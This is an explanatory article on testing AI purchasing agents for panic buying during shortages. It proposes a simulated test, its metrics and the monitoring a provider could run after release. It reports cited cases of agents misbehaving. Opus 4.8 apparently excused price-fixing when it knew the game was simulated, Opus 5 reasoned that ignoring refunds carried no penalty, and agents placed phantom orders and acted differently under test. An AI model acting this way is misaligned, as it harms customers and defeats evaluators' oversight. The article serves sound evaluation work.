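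These incidents come from a small number of games. Opus 5's Arena results come from six runs, and the main Vending-Bench 2 score averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. Andon Labs also told the agents to earn more than their rivals, while a household would usually ask its agent to keep the cupboard stocked.

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger simulated market, built at Microsoft, with up to 100 customer agents and 300 businesses. It doesn't test scarcity, because each customer wants a different order. But the agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which gave a fast reply a 10- to 30-fold advantage over a better offer. In a shortage, many agents could buy out the quickest supplier this way while others still had stock.

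Most of the models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many the search returned. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the benefit to customers fell by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4 and by 4% with GPT-4o. Newer models may search better, but an agent that handles long lists badly could report that a product is unavailable when it isn't.

### A test with many buyers and one shelf

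A test of scarcity could start with one shop and 100 households, each with its own agent. Eighty households need one pack a week and 20 need two, so together they use 120. Each pack a household is short in a week costs it $200 for ten of the households and $20 for the rest. The shop has 24 spare packs and normally receives 120 a week. Each agent has data on its own household's needs, stock and past deliveries, but not on those of other households.

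In week 5, every agent reads that deliveries may fall by a tenth for two weeks. If they do, the shop receives 24 fewer packs, which its 24 spare packs exactly replace. If any household still goes without, the agents' buying caused it. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this "competitive resource overreach", in which reasonable requests together exceed the supply even though a workable division exists. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that earlier tests of shared resources left open how far agents fell short of what they could have sustained. That gap is easy to measure here because the best possible result is that no household goes without.

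A harsher version would cut deliveries by 40%, so that some households must go short, and would show which ones do. The severity could also change which mix of models works best. In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026), seven agents competed for a resource with room for one to six of them. In the baseline, identical agents each took turns at random, with a probability that matched the available room. Agents that used different models and learned from experience overloaded the resource more often than the baseline when there was room for fewer than half of them, and less often when there was room for more than half. The result supports random turns at the right rate but doesn't show that identical language models are safer, because the baseline agents didn't use a model to decide.

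The table lists what the test would vary.

| Condition | Settings |
|---|---|
| Share of agents on one model | 10%, 50%, 100% |
| Alarm | None, false, true |
| Allocation rule | First come, in proportion to orders, equal shares |
| Hoarding by a rival | Hidden, visible to all |
| Limit of two weeks' use per household | None, announced, enforced |
| Pressure from the client | None, "we must not run out" |

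False alarms should be tested in separate games. They caused most of the loss for two of the four models in Joo and colleagues' typhoon study, and early alerts increased stockpiling in Cui and colleagues' simulated drug market. Tests should also distinguish between announced limits and enforced ones. In Vending-Bench Arena, every complaint to management received the same automated reply and led to no action. In one run, Opus 5 reasoned that ignoring customers' refund requests carried no clear penalty.

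A test using the proportional rule would show whether agents place phantom orders. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Zhang and Chen, 2026) describes a simpler game of this kind, in which agents bid for shares of a fixed resource without knowing how many rivals they have. A test of purchasing agents would also specify how much each client needs, so that researchers could tell a large order from an inflated one.

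Testing every combination of conditions in the table would require 324 versions of the game. Playing each version 71 times, with 100 agents deciding every week for 30 weeks, would take about 69 million decisions and cost up to $80,000 at *MANGO Arena*'s prices. Changing one condition at a time from a standard game requires only 11 versions and costs up to $2,700. The savings could pay for testing combinations that seem dangerous, such as visible hoarding with an unenforced limit.

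The test should measure five things:

- *Unmet need among others.* This is the number of packs that clients needed but didn't get, weighted by the cost of going without. To judge one agent, researchers can replace it with a simple rule and see how the other 99 households' losses change on average over many games.
- *Peak demand.* This is the largest number of packs requested, not sold, in any week, divided by the normal 120.
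- *The worst run.* Two models with the same average may differ greatly in their worst game, and clients will remember a week without formula better than an average.
- *Honesty of orders.* The shop asks each agent what its client needs and allows free cancellation. Researchers can then compare the agents' answers, orders and cancellations with the true needs.
- *Return to normal.* This is the number of weeks after the alarm until requests stay within 5% of 120. In the earlier 100-household example, recovery took about 20 weeks, so a 12-week game would end too soon.

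Testers should also run the same games with simple rules in place of the AI agents, such as buying only what the household uses each week or keeping a fixed target stock. These rules may be hard to beat. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), language models that had to share limited capacity coordinated no better than people or simple baselines.

The tests should include people too, because without an agent, a frightened shopper would often be doing the buying. Jiang and colleagues found that language models' orders varied much less than people's, but the human figures came from separate studies. Amar plans to have student teams play with the same rules and disruptions as the models, which will make the comparison fairer. Running 71 games with 100 people each would take 7,100 volunteers, so a human version would need smaller groups, compared with groups of agents of the same size.

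### Agents that know they are in a test

An agent that recognizes a simulation may behave worse because it believes nobody will really go short. According to Andon Labs, Opus 4.8 was often aware that its vending business was simulated, which may have helped it excuse price-fixing. The same awareness can also make an agent more careful. In one exchange, Opus 4.8 turned down a price deal as "risky and probably against the rules", and Andon Labs thinks it generally refused such deals to avoid penalties in the simulation. Andon Labs based these interpretations on selected passages and didn't compare the same agent with and without the belief that it was in a test.

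*MANGO Arena* has a similar limitation. It found few violations, but it tested only agents whose prompt included a notice that the game recorded them. Amar plans to compare these agents with agents that don't get this notice, and to leave some rules unenforced.

A test of shortages should also remove the notice, but that won't hide every clue, since a shop with exactly 100 customers and one product looks artificial. A firm could also run the agent on its live inventory records and supplier messages while software holds back the orders, so that the test takes no stock from other buyers. This would show what the agent would order in real conditions, but not how other buyers would respond, so it can't replace the test with many agents.

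### What to watch after release

A provider can detect a run that no single client would notice. Suppose it serves 200,000 households that each buy one pack a week, at times spread evenly over the week. It should see about 1,190 orders an hour, and if the households act independently, random variation has a standard deviation of about 35. A 10% rise adds 119 orders, more than three standard deviations. Real shopping has busy hours, so the provider should compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. It could still spot a surge long before the shelves are empty.

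Failures came early in Fu and colleagues' games, so a weekly report would probably arrive too late. The provider should track orders for reserve stock separately from orders for current use, because a jump in reserve orders is a better sign of panic. It should also track cancellations, which can reveal phantom orders, and requests for items that were out of stock. It should count failed calls separately, because a technical fault can look like a fall in demand, and the orders that follow can look like a surge.

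Providers should watch a model update as closely as a news alert. A provider can move a small share of clients to the new version first and compare their orders with everyone else's on the same day. If the new agents hold twice as much stock after the same warning, the provider can stop the rollout.

A provider sees only its own clients' orders, while a shop sees orders from all its customers but may not know which of them are agents, or that orders from several apps come from the same model. If agents identified themselves and their model when they ordered, shops could notice when agents from different providers were reacting in the same way.

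Someone also needs the authority to act on an alarm. TechRepublic draws this lesson from the vending test, where complaints changed nothing. A surge in orders may reflect real need, as in an outbreak, so the person on duty should be able to pause orders for reserve stock while letting orders for current use continue.
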